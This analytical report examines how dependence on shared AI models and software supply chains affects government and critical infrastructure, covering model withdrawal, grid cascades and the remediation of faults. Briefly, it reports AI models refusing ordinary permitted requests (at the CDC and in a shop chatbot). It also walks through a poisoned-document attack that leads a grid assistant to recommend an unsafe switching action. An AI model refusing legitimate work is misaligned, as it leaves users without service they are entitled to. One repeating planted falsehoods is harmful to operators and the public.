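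Both Michael and Sankar had reasons to describe the change as a success, and there is no independent measure of how much time or quality was lost. The seven months is also not a direct guide for other operators. The department had an order from the top, a large budget and suppliers eager for the work; OpenAI announced a deal within hours of the designation. A small water company would have none of these, though it would also have fewer tools to change and no classified networks. A supplier new to classified networks might take much longer to bring in, as Anthropic's security clearance had required 18 months of vetting.

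Michael told Vincent and other reporters that relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because the supplier might have fallen behind its competitors.

### Retirement of model versions

Suppliers also routinely withdraw models, because old versions occupy expensive computers that could run newer ones. Anthropic's policy in 2025 was to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. In April 2025, OpenAI gave developers three months' notice that it would withdraw a preview of GPT-4.5. Users of a chat product may get less notice. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same day, then restored it for paying users within days after complaints. Developers who called GPT-4o directly kept their access.

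A 60-day notice is less than a third of the time the Pentagon needed. Moving to the same supplier's next version is normally easier than changing suppliers, since the contract and many of the connections can stay. But every operator still using the old version must move by the same date, and small software firms that serve several operators may have to retest all their products at once.

| | Warning | Operators affected at once | Substitute |
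|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty update: CrowdStrike, July 2024 | None | Thousands of organisations | Little use until staff had repaired each computer |
| Outage: Amazon, October 2025 | None | Thousands of organisations | Useful mainly to operators who had prepared one elsewhere |
| Withdrawal: Claude, 2026 | 180 days for the Pentagon; none for most other agencies | Federal agencies and defence contractors | Available, but it needed testing and approval |
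| Retirement of a version | Usually weeks or months | Every customer still using the version | Usually the supplier's next version |

The Claude order affected fewer organisations than the other failures because it came from one government and applied to its own agencies and contractors. A supplier's bankruptcy or an export ban could take a model away from operators in many countries, possibly with as little warning as an outage and with no prospect of the service returning.

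### Why a substitute is rarely equivalent

A substitute model may be just as capable and still do the job worse at first, because people have built the rest of the system around the old one. The software firm behind the water company's assistant will have spent months adjusting the assistant's instructions until the old model, such as Claude, wrote usable repair tickets. Another model might put the pump's number in a different place, and the work-order system might then reject the ticket or assign it to the wrong pump.

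Even two versions of a model from one supplier can behave differently enough to cause trouble. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude instead of the government version, and the model refused some of the agency's requests. Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

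An overall test score can hide such differences. Suppose the old and new models each read 950 of 1,000 pump alarms correctly, and half of their errors are on the same alarms. The new model then misreads 25 alarms that the old one read correctly. The firm's tests may not include those alarms, because developers tend to add test cases after seeing a model fail.

A hospital's safety review or an agency's security clearance covers a particular model in a particular setting, so the evidence behind it may not apply to a replacement model. An operator can prepare a second model in advance but then has to keep the instructions, tests and approvals for both models up to date.

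It is hard to tell from the Pentagon's experience whether the replacements were better or worse than Claude. In February, a senior official told Axios that competing models "are just behind" for specialised government work (*Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment*, 2026). By September, Michael was saying that military users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster. The competing models may have improved in those seven months, but Michael was also defending his own decision.

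Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes of work with Claude at home would take four hours on government systems. The official blamed the department's general AI platform, which did not let staff build AI agents or connect a model to their email. The difference was therefore due more to the tools and access around the models than to the models themselves.

Users also have to learn a new model's mistakes. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that she worried about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much, early in the change. Staff who had learned where Claude tended to go wrong might keep checking for those errors and miss the new model's. The heaviest users, who had built the most elaborate routines around Claude, would be most at risk.

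## How an AI failure reaches physical operations and other sectors

An AI fault can stop a pump or black out a town only if it affects operational technology, the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as valves, switches and signals. It can do this by misleading the people in charge of the equipment, giving them a bad forecast or schedule, or controlling the equipment directly.

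### Advice, forecasts and control

The water company could use AI in all three ways. Its assistant advises an engineer, who can ignore the advice. A forecasting program predicts tomorrow's demand, and the company fills its reservoirs to match, so a bad forecast could leave a district short of water without anyone making an obvious mistake. An AI controller sets a pump's speed before anyone has looked at the decision.

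*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from nine agencies in seven countries, including the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes where each kind of AI usually runs. Predictive models trained on sensor data run closest to the equipment, where they check for unusual readings or signs of wear. Large language models typically run on the office network, sometimes using data exported from the plant.

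Forecasting and maintenance are the most established uses of AI at utilities. In the survey behind L.E.K. Consulting's *AI Breaks Out*, 62% used AI to forecast energy demand and 53% used it to monitor equipment or predict maintenance needs.

AI that advises control-room staff is newer. When six grid operators from Europe, Australia and the US discussed their use of AI in September 2024, most were still exploring it for operations, according to ISON's *Artificial Intelligence in Power Systems* (2024). A year later, California's grid operator was piloting Genie, an assistant that helps staff work out how equipment outages will affect the grid. *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, from Genie's maker, OATI, describes a related tool that answers questions from operating procedures and past data, and cites its sources.

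AI that controls equipment remains uncommon. Verdantix's *Market Insight* finds that security, regulatory and operational risks limit its use in real-time autonomous control. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), an Idaho National Laboratory report, also describes a cautious industry but gives one successful example. Entergy Louisiana uses AI on smart-meter data to predict transformer failures and reroute power automatically, and the system has reportedly prevented 536 outages. Some modern industrial controllers run small trained models that balance loads or keep equipment in a safe state.

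Reports differ on how widely AI has been adopted. In Cisco's *2026 State of Industrial AI Report for Utilities* (2026), 62% of more than 175 utility decision-makers reported broad or mature use of AI in industrial operations. The International Energy Agency found that adoption in the energy industry was slow and fragmented, according to Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*. Cisco sells industrial networks and surveyed only companies with revenues above $100 million, so its figure probably overstates adoption across the industry. Neither finding shows how many utilities let AI operate a switch.

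### A bad switching instruction

*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review from Australia's national science agency, describes how an AI fault might disturb an electricity grid. In its scenario, a transmission company buys an assistant that looks up engineering manuals, incident tickets, notes on the grid's layout and suppliers' advisories. An attacker alters one of these sources. During an emergency, the assistant recommends a switching action, such as disconnecting a line, that is unsafe but looks like normal procedure. An operator who is short of time and overloaded with alarms accepts it. The action strains neighbouring systems, and other programs reuse the same false information, which slows the recovery.

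This is an illustration that Thapa and colleagues did not simulate. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that evidence for one step in a chain of failures does not support the whole chain. The paper is about much larger disasters, but the point also applies here.

| Step | Status | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A grid operator uses an assistant that reads its documents | Observed | California's pilot |
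| An attacker alters a document, and the assistant repeats the false advice | Shown in experiments | False texts planted in question-answering systems |
| A hurried operator accepts the advice | Shown in experiments | Simulated flights |
| A wrong switching action overloads neighbouring systems | Observed, without AI | Arizona, 2011 |
| Other programs reuse the false information and slow the recovery | Assumed | An alarm failure in Ohio in 2003 was similar |

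In 2024, Zou and colleagues added five false texts per question to a collection of millions. AI systems that searched the collection then gave the attacker's chosen answer about 90% of the time. This result may not apply as well to power grids, because the questions were about other subjects and fewer outsiders can edit a grid company's manuals than a public website. False text is more likely to enter through suppliers' advisories, because they come from outside and many companies receive the same ones.

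The evidence on hurried operators comes from aviation. In 1999, Skitka and colleagues had students fly a simulated aircraft with an automated aid. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, the students followed it about 65% of the time, even though reliable instruments contradicted it. Trained grid operators might do better, but related experiments found similar errors among professional pilots. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) that machine learning can help its staff make faster decisions at critical moments. Staff also have the least time to check a recommendation at those moments.

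The Arizona case shows how much damage one wrong action can do. On 8 September 2011, a technician at a substation skipped a step while disconnecting equipment, and a major power line shut down. Its power moved to other lines and overloaded them. Within eleven minutes, about 2.7 million customers in Arizona, southern California and Mexico had lost electricity. Engineers design grids to survive the loss of any one line, so most switching errors have no such effect. Investigators found that the companies involved had planned poorly for the loss of this line and could not monitor enough of one another's networks.

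In August 2003, alarm software at an Ohio power company failed without anyone noticing, and for more than an hour the operators did not realise how serious their situation was. The resulting blackout affected about 50 million people. The software contained no AI, and other problems contributed, including overgrown trees that touched power lines. But the case makes it plausible that false or missing information from an AI tool would delay a response.

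The complete sequence is much less likely than any single step, but sharing the document gives it more chances to happen. Suppose, using invented figures, that each time someone consults the altered document, the assistant has a 20% chance of giving the false advice, the operator then has a 20% chance of accepting it, and the resulting action has a 4% chance of overloading the neighbours. All three would happen in one of every 625 consultations on average. If 50 grid companies each consult the document ten times, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one overload is about 55%. The real risk would be lower if the first operator to spot the bad advice warned the others.

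### How one failure causes more

The 2011 blackout also cascaded into other sectors. Sewage pumping stations lost power, and the resulting spills closed beaches. Flights and public transport were disrupted.

A simple model of cascades uses one number, R, the average number of further failures that each failure causes. One initial failure causes R more, those cause R² more, and so on. If R is below 1, the expected total, including the first failure, is

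1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R).

Suppose ten services depend on each service, and each of the ten has a 5% chance of failing when the service it depends on fails. Each failure then directly causes an average of R = 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 more, and the average total, including the first failure, is two. If shared AI tools raise the 5% chance to 8%, R rises to 0.8 and the average total to five. If R were 0.9, the average total would be ten.

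Individual cascades vary widely in size around these averages. With R at 0.8 and independent links, about 43% of initial failures cause no others, while about 5% grow to 20 or more failures. If R reaches 1, the formula no longer applies, and a cascade may continue until someone stops it or no vulnerable services remain.

A shared component can also start many cascades at once. If a faulty AI model stops 50 operators and R is 0.5, the expected total is 50 × 2 = 100 failures. This calculation ignores repairs, counts a closed beach and a closed hospital equally, and assumes there are always more services left to fail. Nobody has measured R for AI failures in critical services, so the calculation is useful mainly for showing how fast the number of failures grows as R approaches 1.

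### Connections missing from physical maps

In 2001, Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly distinguished four kinds of dependency between infrastructures. A dependency may be physical (a pump needs electricity), cyber (a control room needs data), geographic (a cable and a gas pipe share a tunnel) or logical, which covers other connections such as prices and human decisions.

Power and communications networks depend on each other. A power failure can shut down communications equipment, and a communications failure makes it harder for grid staff to monitor and control the grid. In 2010, Buldyrev and colleagues showed mathematically why such pairs can be fragile. A random network in which each point has four links on average keeps a large connected core until about 75% of its points fail. If each point and a partner in a second network of the same kind depend on each other, both cores collapse suddenly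 once about 39% of the points in one network fail.

*Persistent Geospatial Outage Scenario Construction for Interdependent Infrastructure Simulation* (2026) warns that models based only on a network's layout can mislead, because the way the network operates also affects how failures spread. *A Machine Learning Surrogate for Component Criticality Ranking in Interdependent Power-Communication Networks* (2026) compares quick methods for ranking critical components with a detailed simulation of joint power and communications failures. Methods based on the full layout had correlations of only 0.6 to 0.69 with the simulation. The paper's machine-learning method did better, mainly because it included information about which parts of one network depended on the other.

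Shared AI adds dependencies that a map of cables and pipes would not show. Stewart and colleagues describe, for example, VoltWrite, an AI platform that Dairyland Power Cooperative built and now offers to other rural electricity cooperatives. Two cooperatives that use it could receive the same bad advice on the same day, even if they share no power lines. Thapa and colleagues include shared models among the ways that failures spread between systems, but this would be a common-cause failure, because one platform would have misled both cooperatives. A cascade would begin only if one of them lost power and this stopped another service, such as a town's water pumps.

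Thapa and colleagues also argue that AI could spread failures too fast for people to intervene, whereas physical failures take hours and leave time to respond. This overstates the difference, since the 2011 blackout took eleven minutes. AI might still speed up slower physical failures, such as a water shortage that develops over a day.

### How thin the evidence is

The review by Thapa and colleagues covers 226 sources, some of which count under several topics. Of these, 157 deal with new AI capabilities for attack and defence, 65 with ways of compromising AI systems and their supply chains, 40 with who controls the outcome when something goes wrong, 35 with organisations' ability to respond, and only 23 with the spread of failures between systems.

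These figures measure what researchers have written about, so they don't show that cascades are rare. The search method may also have widened the gap, because the keywords included "attack", "defense" and "supply chain" but not "cascade" or "interdependency". However, the team also followed up references and searched in other ways. Thapa and colleagues say the evidence on spread is sparse because such cascades are hard to observe and confirm.

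In 2018, Soltan, Mittal and Poor simulated an attacker who switches on many internet-connected air conditioners and heaters at once. In a model of the Polish grid at its summer peak, a 1% rise in demand caused 263 lines to fail and cut off 86% of the load. The simulation didn't involve AI, but a faulty AI system that controlled enough batteries or appliances could change demand in the same way.

A year later, Huang, Cardenas and Baldick got a less alarming result by modelling automatic protection in more detail, in a simulation of a North American grid with more than 5,000 connection points. The attacks could split the grid and force it to cut off some customers, but the protection prevented a complete blackout in many different cases. The grid's protection may therefore affect how far an AI fault spreads more than the AI does.

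### Why the damage might stay in the office

Existing safeguards can limit the physical effects of an AI failure. Protective relays disconnect a power line when its current or voltage becomes dangerous, whatever an AI assistant has recommended. Staff can also operate much of the equipment by hand. In December 2015, attackers took over the controls at three Ukrainian power companies and cut off about 225,000 customers, but crews went to the substations and restored power within about six hours.

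Separating networks also helps contain attacks. SANS, a security training organisation, reports that attackers moved quickly through industrial networks with few internal barriers, while similar intrusions in well-divided networks were slower and easier to manage. Large supply-chain attacks have often done no known physical damage. For example, attackers used the 2020 SolarWinds compromise for spying, and the European Commission's websites kept running after its data breach.

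Each safeguard has limits. Relays protect equipment by cutting off power, and in 2003 some of them helped spread the blackout by disconnecting overloaded lines. Manual control requires skills that CISA warns staff may lose if they rely on AI. Separate networks would not stop the bad switching instruction, because the operator would read it on one screen and carry it out on another.

An attack that reaches only office computers can still stop a physical service. In May 2021, criminals encrypted office computers at Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company shut the pipeline for five days as a precaution, although there was no sign that the attackers had reached the pipeline's control systems. Supply-chain attacks can have the same effect. In 2017, a malicious update to a Ukrainian accounting program spread malware called NotPetya around the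 world, and some port terminals run by the shipping company Maersk could not handle cargo for days.

SANS's *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (2025) surveyed 330 professionals and found that 21.5% of organisations had suffered an incident affecting industrial systems in the past year, according to OPSWAT (2025), a security company that sponsored the research. About 40% of the incidents caused operational downtime. If each affected organisation had one incident, nearly 9% of all the organisations lost some operating time. These figures cover ordinary attacks rather than AI failures, but they show that attackers do sometimes get past the barriers between office and plant.

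The SANS survey also supports the sceptics in one respect. It found that regulated sites had incidents about as often as others but suffered almost 50% fewer financial and safety impacts. Regulated sites may differ in other ways, such as size and budget, so regulation may not explain the whole difference.

No public case shows an AI fault causing failures to cascade through physical infrastructure. At present, a shared AI failure seems more likely to stop a service by disabling office systems or making managers doubt that it is safe to continue, as the Colonial Pipeline attack did, than by directly operating equipment.

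### Guidance for AI near equipment

The guidance from CISA and its partners advises that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, partly because they can invent plausible but false information. It also recommends limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, and warns that problems with AI that controls equipment can escalate before staff notice them.

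The agencies prefer a design in which the plant sends data to the AI system without giving that system permanent access to the plant. An attacker who took over the AI system could not then use that connection to reach the controls. Operators should also be able to switch off AI features in the products they buy and return to conventional automation or manual control if the AI's performance falls below a set level.

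These measures would do less against the bad switching instruction, because it reaches the equipment through a person. The most relevant advice is to train staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as voltage readings or a separate temperature sensor. Those checks take time and attention, and control-room work already demands more of both, according to a white paper covered by the American Public Power Association.

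The guidance is voluntary, and commercial pressure works against parts of it. Cisco argues that utilities need to move from "human-in-the-loop workflows to machine-to-machine decisioning" to use AI on a larger scale. S&P Global finds that energy companies have invested in AI agents faster than companies in other industries and have put more emphasis on uses that need little or no human intervention. If those investments lead to more automatic control, evidence from today's mostly advisory systems will become less useful for judging the risk.

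## Why divided responsibility leaves problems unfixed

Remediation, the work of ending the harm after a component fails, takes seven steps. Someone has to notice the fault, tell the people affected, find where the component is used, produce a fix, install it, cancel any stolen credentials, and verify that the harm has stopped. An organisation that owns a whole system can order its staff to do all seven. In an AI supply chain, the steps are divided among several organisations, and often the organisation able to carry out a step has no duty to do so.

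Suppose a hospital uses a triage program, which reads a nurse's notes and suggests how urgently each emergency patient needs a doctor. The hospital bought the program from a vendor and paid another firm, an integrator, to adapt it to local forms and connect it to patient records. The program sends the notes to an AI developer's base model through a free software library that volunteers maintain, and it runs on machines the vendor rents from a cloud company. The hospital has contracts with the vendor and the integrator, and the vendor has contracts with the AI developer and the cloud company, but nobody has a contract with the volunteers.

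An attacker then plants credential-stealing code in the library. Some months later, an update to the base model makes the program rank some elderly patients with vague pain as less urgent than they are.

### Seven steps at one hospital

The last column lists the duties that contracts and a hospital's ordinary care for its patients would usually create. Laws in some countries add others.

| Step | Malicious library: who can act | Faulty model: who can act | Who has a duty to act |
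|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the fault | Anyone who examines the code or its network traffic | Nurses and doctors | The hospital, for its patients; nobody for the library itself |
| Tell those affected | The package registry, the volunteers, security researchers | The AI developer and the vendor | Each supplier, to its direct customers, if the contract requires it |
| Find the component | The vendor and the integrator | The vendor, which chose the model | The vendor and the integrator, each for its own part |
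| Produce a fix | The volunteers | The AI developer | Nobody for the library; for the model, whatever the developer promised the vendor |
| Install it | The vendor and the integrator | The AI developer, on its own servers | The vendor, usually with the hospital's approval |
| Cancel stolen credentials | Whoever controls each account | Not needed unless someone broke in | Each account holder |
| Verify | Each organisation, on its own machines | The hospital and the AI developer together | The hospital |

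Nurses are most likely to notice the model fault, but each nurse sees only a few odd rankings, corrects them and moves on. The AI developer could spot a pattern across many hospitals if the cases reached it, but it has no dealings with the nurses. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) points out that even a customer that notices strange behaviour may struggle to work out where in the chain the problem arose and what to do about it.

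Warnings tend to pass from each supplier to its direct customer. The AI developer tells the vendor, the vendor's support desk tells the hospital's IT department, and the IT department tells the emergency ward. If each of these three handovers succeeds 90% of the time, about 27% of warnings never reach the ward. Sometimes nobody knows whom to warn. Some of the credentials from the March 2026 campaign came with no email address, company domain or server name, so they were difficult to link to an owner, according to CPO Magazine's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack Affects Over 2,500 Organizations*.

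Finding the component is difficult because the hospital's inventory lists a triage program and probably omits the library inside it. In June 2026, CISA added a LiteLLM flaw to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. In the entry, reproduced by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, CISA notes that different products may use the component and advises users to ask each vendor whether it has installed the fix. A hospital with 200 software suppliers would have to send 200 enquiries, and some suppliers would have to ask their own suppliers before replying. A bill of materials, which lists the components in a product, would shorten the search if the hospital had one for each product.

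After the volunteers repair the library, the hospital remains vulnerable until the vendor builds the repaired copy into a new version of the program, the integrator checks that its adaptation still works, and the hospital finds a quiet hour to restart the software. By contrast, the AI developer can change the hosted model in minutes, and the other three may not notice.

The stolen credentials might include the vendor's key to the model, the integrator's key to patient records and the hospital's passwords. Only the organisation that holds an account can cancel its credentials, and the attacker needs just one that still works. The Trivy team controlled all its credentials and still missed some when cancelling them. In the hospital's case, three organisations would each have to list every credential it must cancel. The vendor knows which credentials the program could read, but only the hospital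 knows everything its passwords open.

Verification is similarly divided, because the hospital knows what happened to its patients and the AI developer knows what it changed in the model.

The one step the hospital can take alone is to switch the program off and let nurses rank patients by hand. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, call this recourse, meaning that someone halts the harm. They distinguish it from repair, which corrects the harm, and reparation, which compensates for it. Switching the program off protects the next patient, but it doesn't cancel a stolen password or help the other hospitals that use the same model.

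### How far each party can see

In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described the problem of "many hands" in computing, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that it may be impossible to hold any one of them responsible. Cobbe and colleagues argue that AI services have made responsibility harder to assign. A software company used to assemble other people's components into a product that it then controlled. Now each supplier runs its own part as a service and keeps control of it, so typically no one controls the whole chain.

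Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which an organisation cannot see along its chain. An organisation generally knows the companies it deals with directly, and perhaps the companies they deal with. The hospital would know its vendor and might know whose model the vendor uses, but it would probably not know about the library's volunteers or the contractors who labelled the model's training data.

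The horizon makes risks hard to assess before anything fails. A proper assessment requires knowing how the model was made, which the AI developer knows, and how people use it, which the hospital knows. In many chains, nobody knows enough about both.

The system prompt is a small example, because the AI developer, the vendor and the integrator can each add instructions to it. According to *Position is Power* (2025), each organisation in such a chain can see only the instructions it added, although the others' instructions can significantly change the model's behaviour. If the vendor tells the model to explain every ranking and the integrator tells it to be brief, both may be unable to tell why the explanations have become useless.

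*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why a user may never hear about a risk that arose further up the supply chain. A supplier may know about the risk but keep it confidential for commercial reasons. The supplier may not know that it has created one. Or the risk may come from the way several suppliers' technologies interact, in which case it appears only when someone starts to use the finished system. A legal duty to disclose would help only in the first case, because in the other two the suppliers don't yet know about the risk.

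Evidence on how much organisations know about their AI suppliers comes mainly from the survey and workshop by Plexal and GCSCC. The survey's 18 respondents, from 13 organisations, answered multiple-choice questions about their use of AI and what they knew about its suppliers. In September 2025, 17 people from ten organisations, including Microsoft, Cisco, Lloyds Banking Group and BAE Systems, met to discuss the risks under a rule that kept their remarks anonymous. The white paper combines the survey, the discussion and a review of other research.

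The headline figures, 78% with limited or partial visibility and 28% that had changed vendors, match 14 and 5 of the 18 respondents but no whole number of the 13 organisations. Some companies may therefore be counted more than once, and the figures describe respondents better than organisations. Even if the 18 had been a random sample, the true share with poor visibility could be anywhere from about 55% to 91%, and the share that had changed vendors from about an eighth to a half. The respondents' sectors included finance, transport, defence and government but not health, energy or water. "Limited or partial" visibility can mean anything from knowing almost nothing to missing a few details.

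The more useful result for remediation is a list of eleven "grey zones", where control or accountability is fragmented or unclear. Several would block a particular step at the hospital. Different teams or vendors may maintain the stages of a build pipeline, so each may assume that another is watching for bad updates. The hospital has no record of AI tools that staff use unofficially, so it cannot find them. Devices that the maker no longer supports may never receive a fix. Public and private organisations that share data or models without agreeing how to manage the risks together will find it difficult to coordinate their response to an incident. The list reflects the participants' experience, and Plexal and GCSCC did not measure how often each zone causes harm.

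### Why each party leaves the repair to another

A problem can go unfixed even when many people see it, if each of them thinks it is someone else's responsibility. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 people who build AI systems at companies, universities and open-source projects. The interviewees accepted that AI could do harm but usually thought someone else in the chain should deal with it.

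People who made general-purpose tools tended to place responsibility on those who used them. One compared himself to a manufacturer of pipe-making equipment whose customer's pipes end up as gun barrels. Another, who built demonstrations of machine translation, thought the next engineer would know about biased output and that "the final responsibility lies at the client's side". He also said he did not take full responsibility for the framework he used, because it was an open-source project. A technical lead who worked closer to the customers was glad that programme managers kept him out of customer conversations.

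Widder and Nafus trace this attitude to modularity, the practice of dividing software into parts that people can work on without knowing the details of the others. Some earlier studies found that modular software needs fewer repairs and is easier to repair, though the evidence is mixed. But engineers who work this way learn to treat everything outside their own part as outside their job.

Hopkins and colleagues, by contrast, think that AI supply chains have too little modularity, because failures are hard to isolate and correct. The two findings are compatible because the organisations have clear boundaries between their jobs, but the effects of a model cross those boundaries. When the AI developer changes the base model, the integrator's adaptation may behave differently even though the integrator has changed nothing. The vendor can then blame the model, and the AI developer can blame how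 the vendor uses it. Hopkins and colleagues describe people who suffer harm being sent from one support desk to another.

The interviews were about bias and misuse rather than security flaws or outages, and engineers may feel more responsible for a bug in their own code than for how a stranger uses it. Much of the wider theory is also based on argument rather than data. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) notes that researchers have done relatively little to document the relationships between organisations in these chains. Nobody knows how often a repair fails because each party is waiting for another to act.

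### Contracts and volunteers

Suppliers usually write the contracts that could settle who repairs what. Cobbe and colleagues observe that AI services come with standard contracts, at least for smaller customers, in which suppliers disclaim responsibility for the consequences of using the service. They also typically let the supplier change or withdraw the service. Customers have little power to negotiate because they may depend heavily on a large supplier that depends very little on any one of them. Hopkins and colleagues add that weak competition gives suppliers little reason to offer fairer terms.

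Many software and cloud contracts also cap the supplier's liability, often at about what the customer paid in the previous year. When Delta Air Lines sought to recover its $500 million loss from the CrowdStrike failure, CrowdStrike's lawyers replied that the contract capped any liability in the single-digit millions. Delta sued for gross negligence, among other things, and a Georgia judge let most of the case go ahead in May 2025. A cap therefore doesn't always stop a customer from suing for more, but a small hospital might not be able to afford the lawsuit.

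Liability caps weaken a vendor's incentive to repair faults as well as limiting the compensation customers can claim. Suppose, using invented figures, that a fault in the triage program costs each of 50 hospitals £40,000 and that a repair would cost the vendor £500,000. The repair is worthwhile overall because the hospitals lose £2 million between them. But if each contract caps the vendor's liability at £5,000, the vendor would owe at most £250,000 in compensation for leaving the fault in place, which is less than the repair would cost. No single hospital would pay £500,000 to avoid a loss of £40,000, and the hospitals may not know that others have the same problem.

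The vendor might still make the repair to keep its customers. Some respondents in the Plexal and GCSCC survey had changed vendors, so this pressure is real, but it is weak where switching is expensive or where the alternatives use the same base model. Hospitals would have more influence if they bought together.

Volunteers who maintain free software have no contract. Widely used open-source licences, such as the MIT Licence, provide the software "as is", without warranty, and exclude the authors' liability. This is reasonable, because people who give away their work could hardly be responsible for every hospital that uses it. If anyone has a duty to repair the software, it has to be a company that builds it into a paid product, and that company may know much less about the code than the volunteers do.

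Volunteers also have limited time. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* says that programmes inviting outsiders to report flaws, including the one for the data-transfer tool cURL, closed because their backlogs grew too large to handle. Maintainers can still fix flaws after such a programme closes, but vendors that relied on it to find flaws, without paying for it, lose that safeguard.

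### Why a model is harder to repair than a library

If the volunteers stopped work, the vendor could itself repair the library, because the code is open and a competent programmer can change a single line. The vendor could not repair the base model this way, because it has no access to the weights and could not correct them line by line even if it did.

The vendor can still work around the fault, for example by adding a rule that sends every patient over 75 with unexplained pain straight to a nurse, whatever the model suggests. Such a rule is quick to write and easy to check, but it covers only the cases someone has noticed. It also leaves the fault in every other product that uses the model.

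The AI developer can change the model but cannot see what happens in the emergency ward. It may not even know that anyone uses its model for triage, because providers of AI services typically make few checks on who their customers are or what they intend (Cobbe and colleagues, 2023). The vendor's requests arrive under the vendor's name, and the hospital rightly keeps patient outcomes private. The developer could therefore learn little from a complaint that the model is "worse at triage".

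A change that suits most customers can cause trouble for a few. Hopkins and colleagues give the example of a shop whose customer-service chatbot refuses ordinary questions about cleaning products or BB guns because of the base model's safety rules. A triage program could similarly refuse to process a nurse's note about an overdose. If the hospital reported the problem, the AI developer might regard the refusal as correct behaviour rather than a fault.

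Suppose the AI developer retrains the model and the elderly patients' rankings improve. The new version may also rank feverish children differently, and the hospital approved the program based on tests with the old version. The hospital must then choose between keeping a fault it knows about and accepting changes it has not examined. If the developer has already switched every customer to the new version, the hospital may be unable to go back to the old one, as Hopkins and colleagues warn.

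Testing the new version takes time. If the original fault affected one patient in 500, the hospital would need about 1,500 random cases in a row without that error to be 95% confident that the new version makes it less often, and a doctor would have to judge each case. A test limited to elderly patients with vague pain would need far fewer cases, but somebody has to describe the fault precisely enough to design it. To do that, people who each hold part of the knowledge would have to combine it. Sheh and Geappen observe that the end users, who tend to be the most exposed to the risk, are also the least informed about it and the least able to control it.

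### How long known faults stay open

The best historical example of slow repair is the flaw in Log4j, a free library that Java programs use to record events. In late 2021, an engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported that attackers could take over a machine by making it record a certain piece of text. The volunteers who maintained Log4j published a fix about two weeks later. That fix was incomplete, so they published several more in the same month. They had no obligation to repair the flaw, but they finished their part of the work faster than almost anyone else.

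The later steps took years. Google researchers found that in more than 80% of the affected Java packages, Log4j was more than one level down, inside a component of a component. The maintainers at each level had to release a new version before those at the next could use it. In July 2022, a US government review board predicted that vulnerable copies would remain in use for perhaps a decade or longer. The security company Tenable reported that 72% of organisations still had some vulnerable copies that October. It also found that the flaw had returned to 29% of the affected systems after a complete repair, so organisations have to keep checking their systems after fixing them.

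Verizon's annual report on data breaches has more recent figures on how organisations deal with flaws in CISA's catalogue. The more than 13,000 organisations in the study fully fixed only 26% of those flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, according to CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 to 43 days. That median presumably covers only the minority of flaws that were fully fixed, in which case the typical wait is longer. Over the same period, exploiting such flaws overtook using stolen credentials as the most common way into a network, for the first time in the report's 19 years (Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026)).

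*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) gives more detail, using more than a billion repair records that the security company Qualys supplied to Verizon. Qualys counts every copy of a flaw on every machine. In 2025, 35% of copies were still open 28 days after CISA had listed the flaw, up from 27% in 2024, and about 9% seemed to have no prospect of repair soon. These results are compatible with Verizon's 26%, although they look better. If a hospital has ten copies of a flaw and each independently has a 65% chance of repair within 28 days, the chance that it repairs all ten is only about 1%, and an attacker may need only one unrepaired copy.

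Qualys found that the median time from detecting a copy of a flaw to closing it stayed at nine days while the number of copies grew from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years. Abbasi concludes that only automatic repair can keep up. But Qualys sells tools for automatic repair, and automatic updates also brought the malicious LiteLLM releases into many pipelines.

CISA's deadline for the LiteLLM flaw in its catalogue required federal agencies to act within two weeks, a third of the median time in Verizon's study. The vulnerability database of NIST, the US standards agency, gives the listing date as 8 June 2026 and the deadline as 22 June. The fix had probably existed for more than a month when CISA listed the flaw. *U.S. CISA adds a flaw in BerriAI LiteLLM* (Paganini, 2026) reports that attackers exploited another LiteLLM flaw in late April, within days of its disclosure, and the NIST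 entry for that flaw links to the same repaired version, 1.83.7. An organisation that updated promptly in the spring would have been protected from both flaws.

Figures on how many agencies met the June deadline are hard to find. The security-ratings company Bitsight reported in 2024 that organisations missed about 60% of CISA's deadlines in general, and that federal agencies did better than organisations that didn't have to comply.

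Two days after listing the flaw, CISA (2026) issued a new directive telling agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws first. Smith (2026), in *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*, reports that agencies must fix a flaw within three days if it is on an exposed system, attackers already exploit it, they can automate the attack, and it gives them full control. CyberScoop reports that in those cases agencies must also check whether anyone has already broken in. Agencies have 180 days, until 7 December 2026, to meet the new deadlines.

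A veterans' hospital run by the federal government would have to meet these deadlines, but a private hospital would not. Even the veterans' hospital could not repair the library inside its vendor's product. The catalogue entry for LiteLLM requires an agency to stop using the product if no fix is available, so the operator must act even though only the vendor can make the repair.

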